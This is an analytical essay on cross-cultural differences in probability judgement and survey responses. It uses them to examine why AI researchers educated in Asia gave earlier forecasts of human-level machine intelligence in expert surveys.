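| Twelve questions, then six aligned | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
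| Twelve questions, then six unaligned | 62 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Six unaligned, then six aligned | 36 | 1 place | 11 places |

Dropping the six questions caused nearly all of the changes in the country ranking. Alignment alone moved about half of the countries, usually by one place, which can happen when scores are almost equal. A few moved much further. The original study also found that people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less. That link was no longer significant with the aligned scores, but again the difference between the aligned and unaligned six-question scores was not significant.

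The earlier choice of whether to weight respondents also affected the results. When Yang and Ma fitted the four-part model to each country separately, 37 countries met the looser of their two standards with respondents weighted to match the population, and 56 met it without weights. China, India, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that passed only without weights.

### Whether full invariance is necessary

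Some researchers think the requirement is too strict. Yang and Ma cite two such arguments. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that critics overstate the problem and that comparisons can be valid even when equivalence is imperfect. Kusano, Napier and Jost argued in 2025 that psychologists comparing cultures should rarely use invariance tests. In reply to Welzel's group, Meuleman and colleagues argued that questions that aren't equivalent across countries can distort averages, rankings and associations in ways that are hard to tell from real differences.

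One way to address such a dispute is to check whether countries' scores predict outcomes they ought to predict. Higher vaccination rates in countries that report more trust in scientists, for example, would suggest that the scores measure something real, whatever the tests found. But response styles also vary with national conditions, so a score inflated by acquiescence could predict national outcomes quite well without measuring trust. In a study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe, country characteristics such as wealth and corruption explained about 63% of the differences between countries in acquiescence and 75% of those in extreme responding.

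The trust survey gives some support to each side. Alignment barely changed the order of countries, so a broad ranking can hold up even when questions work differently across countries. But alignment corrects only for differences that vary from question to question, so the stable order isn't evidence that the countries share the same response styles. Alignment also can't help if people in some countries understand trustworthiness differently. Yang and Ma note that researchers developed the underlying framework with American online samples.

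In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) combined surveys of 1.14 million people and checked whether the questions that best revealed an attitude in one region also did so in others. The typical correlation between regions was 0.91 for hostility to elites, 0.57 for economic views and 0.28 for social liberalism. They therefore used social liberalism scores only to rank countries, and didn't interpret the distances between the scores.

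Invariance tests have a more basic limitation for AI forecasts: they need several questions, and HLMI is only one. The tests could use the survey's 39 milestones instead, though each respondent saw only four. If one group gave much earlier dates for some milestones but not others, a general habit with numbers would be unlikely to explain the difference. If the group gave every date earlier by the same factor, the test would classify the gap as a real difference in expectations, even if it came entirely from the group's habits in giving dates.

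## Experiments on probability judgement in different countries

To recalibrate a group's forecasts, an analyst needs the group's record on questions with known answers. Psychologists have collected such records in different countries since the 1970s, mostly by quizzing students. A typical question asks whether London or New York is farther north. The participant picks one and says how sure she is, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In these quizzes, a positive bias means overconfidence.

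Most people are overconfident in such quizzes. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, participants were on average 72.4% sure of their answers and got 63.8% of them right.

In the 1960s the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed that Asian students in his American experiments gave different kinds of probabilities from everyone else. He later studied the difference with George Wright at Brunel University in England. Between 1977 and 1980 they published several studies in which Malay, Indonesian, Malaysian Indian and Hong Kong Chinese participants were more overconfident than British ones. Managers and office clerks showed the same gap as students, and asking the questions in English or in the participants' own languages did not change it.

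*Over/Under Confidence* (Burns and Luo, 2014) reports that Wright thought many Asian participants treated an answer as either certain or completely uncertain, and so wrote 100% too often, while British participants thought in degrees of certainty.

These studies measured only calibration, so they couldn't show whether one group was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of the quizzes may also have been harder for the Asian participants, and people are usually more overconfident on harder questions.

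### Students in Beijing, Michigan and Hokkaido

Yates and colleagues dealt with both problems in their 1989 comparison. They tested 62 people in Beijing, mainly psychology students, 44 students at the University of Michigan and 92 at Hokkaido University in Japan. The Chinese and American groups answered 29 questions that the researchers expected to be equally hard for both, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. Both groups got 68% right.

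Their Brier scores were also nearly equal, but the components of those scores in Murphy's decomposition differed. The table pools each country's answers as if they came from a single forecaster.

| | Outcome variance | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | After perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.2174 | 0.0205 | 0.0289 | 0.2258 | 0.1969 |
| United States | 0.2189 | 0.0126 | 0.0141 | 0.2204 | 0.2063 |

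The Chinese students' resolution was about 60% higher than the Americans', and their calibration error was twice as large. Neither group did better than someone would have by writing 68% for every answer.

Half of the Chinese students' calibration error came from answers they marked 100%. They wrote 100% for 47.7% of their answers, but only 82.6% of those were right, which adds 0.477 × 0.174², or 0.014, to the calibration error. About a quarter of all their wrong answers were ones they had marked 100%. The response sheet allowed only multiples of ten, so some students who wrote 100% may have felt only 97% sure.

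Perfect recalibration would turn each of these 100% answers into 83%, and the Chinese group would then lead by 0.0094. Its better resolution accounts for 0.0079 of that lead, and its slightly higher share of right answers accounts for the rest.

Each group's gain is an upper bound because the correction was calculated from the same answers it was applied to, as in the example of the 20 milestones. The frequencies would be different on a new quiz. The Chinese group gave 1,775 answers, but they came from 62 people answering the same 29 questions, so one odd question could shift 62 answers at once.

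The correction could make calibration worse on an easier quiz. If the students were right 95% of the time when they wrote 100%, the squared calibration error for each such answer would be 0.05², or 0.0025, without the correction and 0.12², or 0.0144, if 100% were replaced with 83%. It would be fairer to calculate the correction from half of the questions and test it on the other half.

Pooling everyone's answers can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the group were overconfident and the other half equally underconfident, the average bias would be zero. Yates and colleagues therefore scored each person separately as well. These are the median results:

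| | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Brier score | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.212 |
| Bias | +0.134 | +0.084 | +0.072 |
| Calibration error | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Resolution | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Slope | 0.117 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| Scatter | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

The Chinese students had significantly more bias and scatter than the Americans, but also a steeper slope and better resolution. The difference in calibration error between these two groups was just short of statistical significance. The Japanese students didn't differ significantly from the Americans on any measure, but their resolution was almost as high as the Chinese students' and not significantly different from it.

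The calibration errors and resolutions in this table are two to four times as large as the pooled ones, because each person answered only 29 questions and small samples inflate both figures. The steeper Chinese slope also exaggerates the difference in knowledge, since people who spread their probabilities more widely get a steeper slope. Calculated from the medians, the correlation between a person's stated certainty and being right was about 0.29 in both China and Japan and 0.26 in the United States. The Chinese students were a little better than the Americans at telling when they were right, but much more overconfident.

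### Ranges instead of probabilities

In another part of the study, the researchers asked 60 students at Peking University and 54 at Michigan about 20 quantities each. Half of the quantities already existed, such as the area of Australia, and half lay in the future, such as the temperature in Guangzhou or Miami a few days later. For each one, the students gave seven values, including one that they thought the true figure had only a 1% chance of falling below and one that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. The true figure should therefore fall outside these two limits 2% of the time. It did so far more often:

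| | Existing quantities | Future quantities | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 59.8% | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| United States | 53.8% | 41.4% | 47.6% |

Both groups were very overconfident, the Chinese group more so. In both groups, most of the true values outside the students' ranges were above the upper limit, so the students tended to underestimate the quantities, but far more than the expected 1% of true values also fell below the lower limit.

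The researchers knew that asking for limits in this way produces narrower ranges than other methods. They used it because they wanted to compare the groups, so the gap between the countries is more informative than the overall level. The conditions weren't quite equal, though, because the Chinese students answered in group sessions, while the Americans filled in booklets at home and were told not to look anything up.

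Both groups were less overconfident about the future, which is somewhat encouraging for forecasting. But the improvement may have come from more familiar subjects, since people know roughly how hot Miami gets but few know the length of the Yangtze.

Wright and a colleague reported in 1982 that the gap between British and Asian participants disappeared for questions about future events, such as whether a national leader would die within 30 days. In the ranges Yates and colleagues studied, the gap between the Chinese and American students was instead larger for future quantities (12 points) than for existing ones (6 points).

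### Whether people believe the numbers they write

Yates and colleagues acknowledged that the national differences might reflect only response bias. A Chinese and an American student could feel equally sure of an answer, but one could write 100% and the other 85%.

The Chinese students' better resolution is some evidence against this, because a habit of writing higher numbers can raise a person's bias and slope but not her resolution. But the Americans may have lost resolution by writing the same number for different degrees of certainty.

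A more direct test would infer people's beliefs from their choices instead of asking for them. Suppose Lin has answered that London is farther north than New York. She then chooses between winning $10 if her answer is right and winning $10 if she draws a red ball from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. If she bets on her answer, she is presumably more than 80% sure of it, whatever probability she would have stated.

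If overconfidence came only from how people fill in a scale, it should shrink under such a test. But people who enjoy betting on their own knowledge might bet on their answer even when they think the bag offers better odds, which would make them seem surer than they are.

Changing the answer format is another way to look for response styles. In *Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge*, Turkish and American participants expressed their certainty as percentages, pie diagrams or odds. Like the Chinese students, the Turkish participants were better than the Americans at telling their right answers from their wrong ones but worse calibrated. This was true in all three formats, so a habit peculiar to percentages can't explain it, although a general preference for strong statements could.

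The language people answer in seems to affect how overconfident they are. In *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Lechuga and Wiebe (2011) first found that 100 Mexicans were more overconfident than 108 Americans. They then assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans at random to answer in English or Spanish, and those who answered in Spanish were more overconfident. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had the same knowledge and upbringing on average. Lechuga and Wiebe attribute the difference to the culture that each language brings to mind. Some people may instead have understood the questions less well in one of the languages, and so made more mistakes without noticing.

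The review *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites brain-scan studies in which an area at the front of the brain was more active in Westerners than in people from less individualistic cultures while they assessed themselves. The reviewers conclude that differences in confidence don't come only from social rules about expressing it. These studies are weak evidence about probability judgement, because the scans don't show how sure anyone was of a particular answer.

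### Easy questions and hard ones

Groups often differ in the share of questions they answer correctly, which makes their confidence hard to compare. Burns and Luo tried to make the groups more alike by testing 774 first-year psychology students at the University of Sydney, all of whom had met the same entry requirements. They grouped the students by first language. Each student answered 16 questions in English, half with two possible answers and half with four.

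| First language | Possible answers | Right | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 76.2% | 71.9% | −4.3 points |
| East Asian | 2 | 64.7% | 66.3% | +1.6 points |
| English | 4 | 64.6% | 55.2% | −9.4 points |
| East Asian | 4 | 52.0% | 50.2% | −1.8 points |

The students with an East Asian first language were less confident than the native English speakers, but they got many more answers wrong, so their confidence was higher relative to their results. This made them slightly overconfident on questions with two possible answers. On questions with four, both groups were underconfident, and the East Asian group was much better calibrated. So the same gap between groups can appear as overconfidence in one quiz and better calibration in another.

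Stankov and Lee (2014), in *Overconfidence across world regions*, studied samples from 33 countries. They found that regions differed more in their scores on a cognitive ability test than in their confidence about their answers, so regions with low scores were the most overconfident. People who find a test hard seem to lower their confidence, but not by enough.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese students in the 1989 study did at least as well on the quiz as the Americans but were still more overconfident. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* also cites research in which people from China and India, but not Japan, were more overconfident than Americans, and notes that the difference remained after researchers controlled for the share of right answers.

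### Beyond quiz questions

Yates, Lee and colleagues (1998) looked beyond general knowledge in *Cross-Cultural Variations in Probability Judgment Accuracy*, and their participants included Taiwanese students. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023) reports that national differences have also appeared when people diagnosed fictional diseases. Such diseases are useful for comparing countries because nobody can have learned about them at school.

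On these other tasks, studies have found better resolution among Chinese participants more consistently than they have found overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001), Chinese participants weren't overconfident about how accurately they remembered brands, and their confidence followed their accuracy more closely than Westerners' did. *Isolating cultural contributions to metacognition* compared students in Beijing and London, matched for income and general intelligence, on a visual judgement task. The Beijing students were better at evaluating their own decisions, and the difference lay in how they processed a decision after getting it wrong.

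Ackerman and colleagues used 30 problems based on the tangram, a puzzle with seven geometric pieces. Each problem showed the outline of a figure made from six of the pieces. Participants chose the missing piece and then rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The 74 Chinese students had the best resolution, followed by 143 Israeli students and then 77 adults from Europe and North America. The Western group was more overconfident than the Israeli group, and the Chinese group's calibration didn't differ significantly from either.

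This comparison favoured the Chinese and Israeli groups because they were students from selective engineering programmes, while the Western group came from the general public through an online platform. The Chinese students also spent more than twice as long on the problems as the Westerners and solved about 50% more of them. The extra time may have helped them notice which answers were doubtful, so their better resolution could reflect effort more than a lasting skill.

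*The Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (Ye, Liu and Xu, 2018) reviewed studies that used general-knowledge questions and studies that used realistic questions, many of them about future events such as the weather, share prices and sports matches. On general-knowledge questions, East Asians were consistently more overconfident than Westerners. On realistic questions, either Westerners were more overconfident or there was no difference. Ye, Liu and Xu suggest that the form of the task, its difficulty or the choice of participants may be responsible, but they know of no agreed explanation. Using quiz results to correct a group's forecasts could therefore push the forecasts in the wrong direction.

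### Three meanings of overconfidence

Some of the contradictions come from using the word "overconfidence" for different things. People can overestimate how well they did, wrongly think they did better than others, or be too certain of a belief. The calibration of probability forecasts concerns the last of these. The three don't have to go together, since a person can be too certain that she is worse than most at mathematics.

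In a study of how people rank themselves, 93% of American drivers thought they were more skilful than the median driver in the room, compared with 69% of Swedish drivers. Research of this kind usually finds East Asians less overconfident than Westerners, and sometimes underconfident, which is the opposite of the quiz results. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself favourably self-enhancement, and it may have little effect on how sure people are of their answers to quiz questions.

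*Overconfidence Across Cultures* (Moore, Dev and Goncharova, 2018) measured all three kinds of overconfidence in people from the United States, Britain, India and China. A second study compared Americans and Indians. Indian participants overestimated their own performance more than the others did, but there were no consistent national differences in the other two kinds, including excessive certainty. Making the task harder changed answers in the same way across cultures, which suggests that the measures worked similarly in each country. The researchers concluded that earlier findings of more overconfidence in collectivist cultures might be less robust than reported.

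Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, tried to measure two kinds of overconfidence at once, without asking for percentages. They tested students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, and divided the Canadians into those of European and those of East Asian origin. Each participant took a mathematics test and a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, participants predicted their rank among the students at their university by spreading ten coins over ten ranges, from the bottom tenth to the top tenth. The middle of the spread showed where a person expected to rank, and its width showed how sure they were. Some participants, chosen at random, used real coins and kept those they placed in the correct range, while the others used worthless tokens.

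Overconfidence depended heavily on the task, on whether people had already taken the test, and on whether money was at stake. The effect of money also differed among the four groups. Some combinations of these factors produced overconfidence, others underconfidence and others accurate predictions, so the researchers rejected the idea that overconfidence is a universal human trait.

The payment rule makes the width of the spread hard to interpret. Suppose a Canadian student believes that she has a 40% chance of ranking in one range, 20% in each of the two next to it, and 10% in each of the two beyond those. She can expect to win $2.60 if she places her ten one-dollar coins to match, but $4 if she puts them all on the most likely range. The rule isn't proper, because it rewards her for looking more certain than she is, and only a dislike of risk would make her spread the coins. A group that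 enjoys gambling would therefore look more certain of its ranking than a cautious group with the same beliefs.

The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell how wide a spread should have been without repeating the procedure many times. Their measure of where people expected to rank is more reliable, because they could compare each person's expected rank with their actual rank.

### Explanations for the differences

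One account is that people look for arguments for and against each possible answer and base their confidence on the balance. A student who remembers that Ireland is cool and famous for its potatoes may be 95% sure that potatoes prefer cool climates. If she also remembers that potatoes come from Peru, which is near the equator, her confidence may drop to 70%.

Ye and colleagues describe how differences in schooling could affect this process. On this view, Chinese schools encourage pupils to memorise and carry on what earlier generations knew, while American schools encourage them to criticise and to challenge one another. Americans would then think of more objections to their first answer and feel less sure of it.

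This account fits the bias in the quiz results but not the resolution. People who overlook objections should find it harder to tell a sound answer from a doubtful one, yet the Chinese students were slightly better at this than the Americans. The account also doesn't explain the studies in which Westerners were more overconfident. Researchers could test it by asking a random half of the participants in each country to write down an objection before stating their confidence. If a lack of objections causes the gap between countries, the gap should be smaller among the participants who wrote one down.

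Wright's idea of black-and-white thinking fits the large number of 100% answers from Chinese students and their confidence ratings in the tangram experiment, which were more extreme than those of the other groups. But an explanation based on East Asian culture is harder to support, because Japan shares much of that culture and its students resembled the Americans. Turkish participants also showed the same pattern as the Chinese.

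Yates and colleagues therefore suggested that present economic and social conditions might matter as much as cultural tradition, or more. Industrial societies may demand precise statements of uncertainty, and China in the 1980s may have rewarded people more for knowing the right answer than for stating their confidence accurately. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the gap between Chinese and American students should have narrowed as China grew richer. The lack of a consistent gap in the newer studies fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because those studies also used different tasks.

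Holistic reasoning, a tendency to look at the whole instead of the parts, is another common explanation for differences between cultures. Lechuga and Wiebe found that it did not explain the gap between Mexicans and Americans.

### Quizzes, students and forecasts

The choice of questions may create part of the overconfidence in quizzes. For example, anyone who reasons that colder cities are usually farther north will confidently pick New York over London, which is farther north but has milder winters. Quiz writers like such exceptions. Overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers instead draw questions at random from a subject, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*. A set of exceptions may also be trickier for people in one country than in another, even if both groups answer the same number of questions correctly.

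The participants were also not typical of their countries. The Beijing group in the 1989 quiz took part as an exercise in a course on judgement, and the students at Michigan and Hokkaido were unrepresentative too. Most studies compare one or two Asian countries with the United States or Britain, and the most detailed data are nearly forty years old.

None of these experiments tested professionals making forecasts in their own field. Yates and colleagues asked in 1989 whether meteorologists, doctors and economic forecasters would show the same national differences as the students they had tested. Differences found among students new to the task might disappear after a few years of regular feedback, which weather forecasters get and AI forecasters lack.

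## Why researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner

The surveys of AI researchers come closer than any quiz to testing professionals in their own field, because researchers who grew up in different countries answered the same questions about their own work.

### The gap in each survey

In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap between the two countries with the most respondents, 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citations did not predict the date. In a regression that controlled for seniority, citations, gender and question framing, the typical North American date was 2.9 times as far away as the Asian one, and the European date was 1.7 times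 as far.

Grace and colleagues report that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than others in the 2022 survey, but the paper doesn't give the size of the gap. For 2023, they report that the Asian group's forecast date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. The groups contained 624 people with first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from other regions.

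The drop in the gap from 44 years to 11 doesn't show that the groups have converged. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with everyone else, including Europeans, whose forecasts fell between those two in 2016. The combined forecast also fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so 11 years is still a large gap.

For 2019, Zhang and colleagues report that the Asian group's timelines were 49% shorter than the North American group's, but they seem to have read a logarithm as a percentage. The coefficient in their table is −0.47, and e^−0.47 is 0.62, so the timelines were about 38% shorter. They also write that only the framing mattered once they included it in the analysis, but in their table region is still significant at the 5% level, with a slightly larger coefficient. Either way the evidence is weak because, by their own account,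 none of these results would remain significant after a correction for the number of variables they tested.

A 2018 survey suggests the opposite. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) analysed answers from 157 experts who attended AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague. They asked when specialised AI systems would together be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid for, and when a single broadly capable system could do 90% or 99%. In all five scenarios, their regression gives later dates for people living in Asia than for people living in North America, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. They didn't test this difference directly, and with so few people it could be due to chance.

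### Where people studied and where they live

Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped people by where they lived, while the other surveys grouped them by where they took their first degree. Someone who graduated in China and now works in California therefore counts as North American in the first survey and as Asian in the others. If early forecasts come from schooling or from habits learned at home, that person should still give them in California, but if they come from the opinions of the people around them, residence is the better label. None of these surveys reports results both ways.

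The country where someone earned their first degree is also an imperfect guide to their nationality. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it is wrong for up to 20% of people. If a fifth of each of two groups belonged in the other, the measured gap between their averages would be three fifths of the real gap.

"Asia" also groups together Japan, China and India, where people have quite different habits when answering rating scales and quizzes. If such habits caused the gap, Japanese researchers' forecasts should be closer to Americans' than Chinese or Indian researchers' forecasts are. However, China is the only Asian country with its own published forecast date.

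Newer work on risk doesn't fill this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 211 gave a region. Only 17 were from Asia, compared with 91 from North America and 76 from Europe. A percentage based on 17 people has a margin of error of about 24 points either way.

Interviews suggest that researchers in China may be more sceptical than the survey dates imply. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does its own research speeds up progress enormously. A professor from China called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented". Several Europeans reported similar doubts and contrasted them with the mood in Silicon Valley. Only a few interviews support this, and the interviewers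 call the international comparison speculative. This scepticism is also compatible with early dates for HLMI, since a researcher can expect machines to do every task by 2045 and still expect gradual progress.

### What each explanation predicts

The two framings of the question can help distinguish a habit with numbers from a difference in belief. Suppose a researcher believes HLMI has an 11% chance of arriving within 10 years, 31% within 20 and 65% within 40, which puts her 50% date 30 years away. If she habitually adds ten points to every probability, she writes 21%, 41% and 75%, and the curve fitted to those answers reaches 50% after about 24 years. If the survey instead gives her the 50% probability and asks for the date, she answers "30 years", because she has no probability to inflate.

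If she instead exaggerates her certainty, turning 31% into 20% and 65% into 80%, her curve gets steeper but still crosses 50% after about 30 years. When the question fixes the probabilities and asks for years, the same exaggeration brings her 10% and 90% years closer together and leaves her 50% year unchanged. Exaggerated certainty can still move a group's average a little. If Clara, David and Elena from the earlier example wrote only 0% or 100%, their average would cross 50% after 20 years instead of 23. Writing 50% for "no idea" flattens a group's average curve but doesn't change where it crosses 50%.

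| Explanation | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probabilities for everything | Earlier dates | No change | High answers to other percentage questions |
| Exaggerated certainty | Steeper curve, same midpoint | Narrower range, same midpoint | More answers near 0% and 100% |
| Small numbers of years for everything | No change | Earlier dates | Early dates for all milestones in this half |
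| Belief in faster progress | Earlier dates | Earlier dates | Early dates for narrow milestones too |
| Reading HLMI as an easier goal | Earlier dates | Earlier dates | Little gap on plainly worded milestones |
| Different field, age or employer | Earlier dates | Earlier dates | Smaller gap among similar researchers |

Nobody has published the regional gap separately for each framing. The 2016 regression included both region and framing, so the gap it found can't be explained by one region happening to get more of the fixed-probabilities questions. But it estimated a single gap for both framings, so it can't show whether the gap differs between them.

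### Evidence for and against a habit with numbers

The 2023 gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by a habit of giving high probabilities. On the combined curve, the chance of HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, nearly two points a year, and more slowly after that. Moving the 50% date by 11 years therefore takes somewhat less than 20 points. Only about half of the Asian group wrote probabilities, so the habit would have to add 30 to 40 points to each of their answers to produce the whole gap. Someone who believed the chance was 30% would have to write 60% or 70%, and a habit that strong would be hard to miss in the rest of the survey.

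Respondents in the Asian group may have a slight tendency to give higher probabilities when their answers don't have to add up to 100%, and the 2023 questions about risk hint at this. One question asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, so they couldn't give high numbers to everything. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both the Asian and North American groups, and the Asian group was more hopeful overall. Its median for "extremely good" was 15%, compared with 10% in the North American group, and its median for "on balance bad" was 10%, compared with 15%. Other questions asked only for the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster. On those questions, the Asian median was 10%, while the North American and European medians were 5%.

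Expecting HLMI sooner can't easily explain that difference. The question with five outcomes already assumes that HLMI exists, and dropping that assumption should lower the probability of a disaster unless weaker AI could cause one. But these medians are round numbers, so a modest change in how many people wrote 10% could double a group's median.

The 2016 job forecasts suggest that researchers educated in Asia don't have a general habit of predicting earlier dates. Each figure is the number of years until the group expected a 50% chance that machines could do the job, and the last column is the North American figure divided by the Asian one.

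| | Europe | North America | Asia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 1.3 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 | 1.6 |

A researcher who adds ten points to every probability should bring all her dates forward by roughly the same proportion, about a fifth in the example above. But the ratio was 1.0 for truck drivers, 2.0 for retail salespeople and 2.5 for HLMI, and the European group gave the earliest date for automating the work of AI researchers. Different beliefs about particular jobs explain this unevenness more easily than a habit of adding points does, though the groups were small. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations in 2016, which leaves about 30 for each main region, and the table has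 no margins of error.

In the 2019 survey, people who gave early dates for human-level AI did not tend to give early dates for narrow milestones. This is also evidence against a strong answering habit, which should affect all of a person's answers, and equally against the idea that some researchers expect everything sooner. However, each person forecast only three milestones, so the comparison is noisy.

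In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for dates at fixed probabilities, and the Asian group did not give earlier dates. We would expect this if the group tends to give high probabilities. However, the survey also grouped people by where they lived rather than where they were educated, and it asked about different goals, so any of these differences could be the reason.

They also measured how far apart each person's 10% and 90% dates were. People living in Asia gave wider ranges than the comparison group, which combined Africa, South America, Oceania and unknown locations. The difference was significant in two of the five scenarios. The overconfidence that quiz experiments found among Chinese participants might lead to narrow ranges, but it doesn't seem to carry over to these forecasts, or at least not for people living in Asia as a whole.

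### Reading the question differently

All these researchers publish in English, but they may still misread a definition that depends on one word. Somebody who takes "every task" in the definition of HLMI to mean "most tasks" is forecasting something much easier. In 2018, respondents' median forecasts gave specialised systems a 50% chance of doing 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. A group in which many people read "every" loosely could easily forecast HLMI 11 years earlier.

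This explanation fits the near-absence of a gap for truck drivers, since everybody knows what a truck driver does, but it fits the retail figure badly. If it is right, the gap should also be smaller when the question sets an explicit threshold, such as the 2019 survey's 90% of tasks. That year, the Asian group's forecast times were 38% shorter than the North American group's, compared with 65% shorter in the 2016 regression, but the change falls just short of statistical significance.

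Another misreading would push the dates in the opposite direction. In the fixed-years question, each answer should include the one before, but a respondent might think she has to divide 100% among separate periods. If she gives 20% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 50% for the twenty after that, her real 50% date is 20 years away, but the survey team would read it as 40 years away. If people working in a second language made this mistake more often, it would make the Asian group's dates look later than they are.

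Some respondents misunderstood the question. In 2023, the team discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell as the period grew longer, which is impossible. They also dropped 117 answers that added up to 100% from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere. Counting these errors by region would show whether the Asian group understood the question less well. A stronger test would randomly assign bilingual researchers to take the survey in English or in their first language.

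### Who answers

In 2023, people in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to answer the survey. In 2016, 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of non-respondents had a first degree from Asia, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A low response rate reduces a group's weight in the combined forecast but doesn't by itself change the group's own date. People with first degrees from Asia made up 39% of the 2023 respondents whose region is known. If the 84% applies to them, they would make up about 46% of a fully representative sample, and the combined date would be a little under a year earlier.

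Selection could create the regional gap only if the difference between respondents and non-respondents was not the same in Asia as elsewhere. The form of payment is one reason this might have happened. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents were offered $50 as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation, depending on their country, and in some countries only the donation was available. In a pilot, payment had substantially raised the response rate. Where people couldn't keep the money, those who answered may have been more interested in the subject than respondents elsewhere. Interest was related to at least one answer, since people who had thought a lot about the risk of extinction gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

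People with Asian first degrees were also less likely to reply when Zhang and colleagues recontacted the 2016 respondents. They made up only 14% of those who replied, compared with 29% of those who didn't. About a dozen of them replied, too few to show whether the Asian group's forecasts have moved towards everybody else's.

### Field, age and employer

Age and seniority explain little of the gap. The 2016 gap remained after adjusting for years in the field and citations, and in 2023 neither of these had a significant effect on HLMI dates. The 2019 analysis also adjusted for whether people worked at a university and which conference had accepted their papers, and the gap stayed about the same size. In 2023, researchers from the four newly added venues gave HLMI dates that differed by only about three months from those given by researchers from the original two.

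These checks don't cover research specialities or individual employers, which may matter more. In the 2018 survey, the conference people attended had a much clearer effect on their forecasts than where they lived. For the four most demanding scenarios, attendees of the Prague meeting, which was devoted to human-level AI, gave dates about half as far away as the Stockholm attendees did. If Asian universities send more graduates into areas where progress has been fast, those graduates' early dates could reflect what they see at work. The 2023 survey asked people which research area they had worked in longest, so an analyst could compare researchers from different regions within the same research area.

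### What the public data could settle

AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers to the 2022 survey, and the 2023 answers are public too. If the files include each person's region, anyone could run the framing test. In 2023, each framing went to roughly 310 people with Asian first degrees and 490 others. Based on the spread of answers in the 2016 and 2019 regressions, the test would probably detect a difference between the two framings if the gap between these groups were at least 1.5 times as large under one as under the other.

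If the gap appeared in only one half, it would suggest a habit in how people give percentages or dates. If it were similar in both halves, the cause could be different beliefs, different readings of the question or different samples, and regional answers on the 39 narrow milestones would help to tell these apart. Grace and colleagues report regional results for HLMI, the 2016 job questions and the main risk questions, but not for the milestones.

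One question in the survey asks whether progress in the respondent's area was faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it, and 60% chose the second half in 2023. Answering doesn't require a numerical forecast, so if a larger share of researchers with Asian degrees chose the second half, that would suggest that they have seen faster progress, regardless of how they use percentages.

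### Has the earlier group been more accurate?

We don't yet know whether forecasters in some regions are more accurate than those in others. Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can't be scored yet, and the published scores for narrower milestones aren't broken down by region. Zhang and colleagues planned to score their respondents' milestone forecasts and check whether accuracy was related to when respondents expected human-level AI, but the paper doesn't report those scores.

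Later forecasts have moved towards the Asian group's. In 2016 that group's 50% date for HLMI was 2046, while the North American group's was 2090. The whole sample's date was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest wave. Growth in the share of respondents with Asian degrees can account for only a year or two of that shift. This counts in the Asian group's favour, because the evidence of those seven years seems to have moved other researchers towards what the group already expected. But it only shows that the group agreed with later forecasts, which could also be wrong.

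A group that tends to forecast early dates will also seem accurate in any period when AI progresses faster than most people expect. This may have happened with the specialists in the 2022 tournament.

A few of the 2016 job forecasts are now due. The Asian group gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2026. The North American group gave about 20%, if its forecast curve had a similar shape. The result would favour the Asian group by 2.5 to 1 if machines could do this by 2026, and the North American group by 1.6 to 1 if they couldn't, so this one question can't settle much, even if judges could agree on the answer. The truck-driver forecasts can't show which group forecast better.

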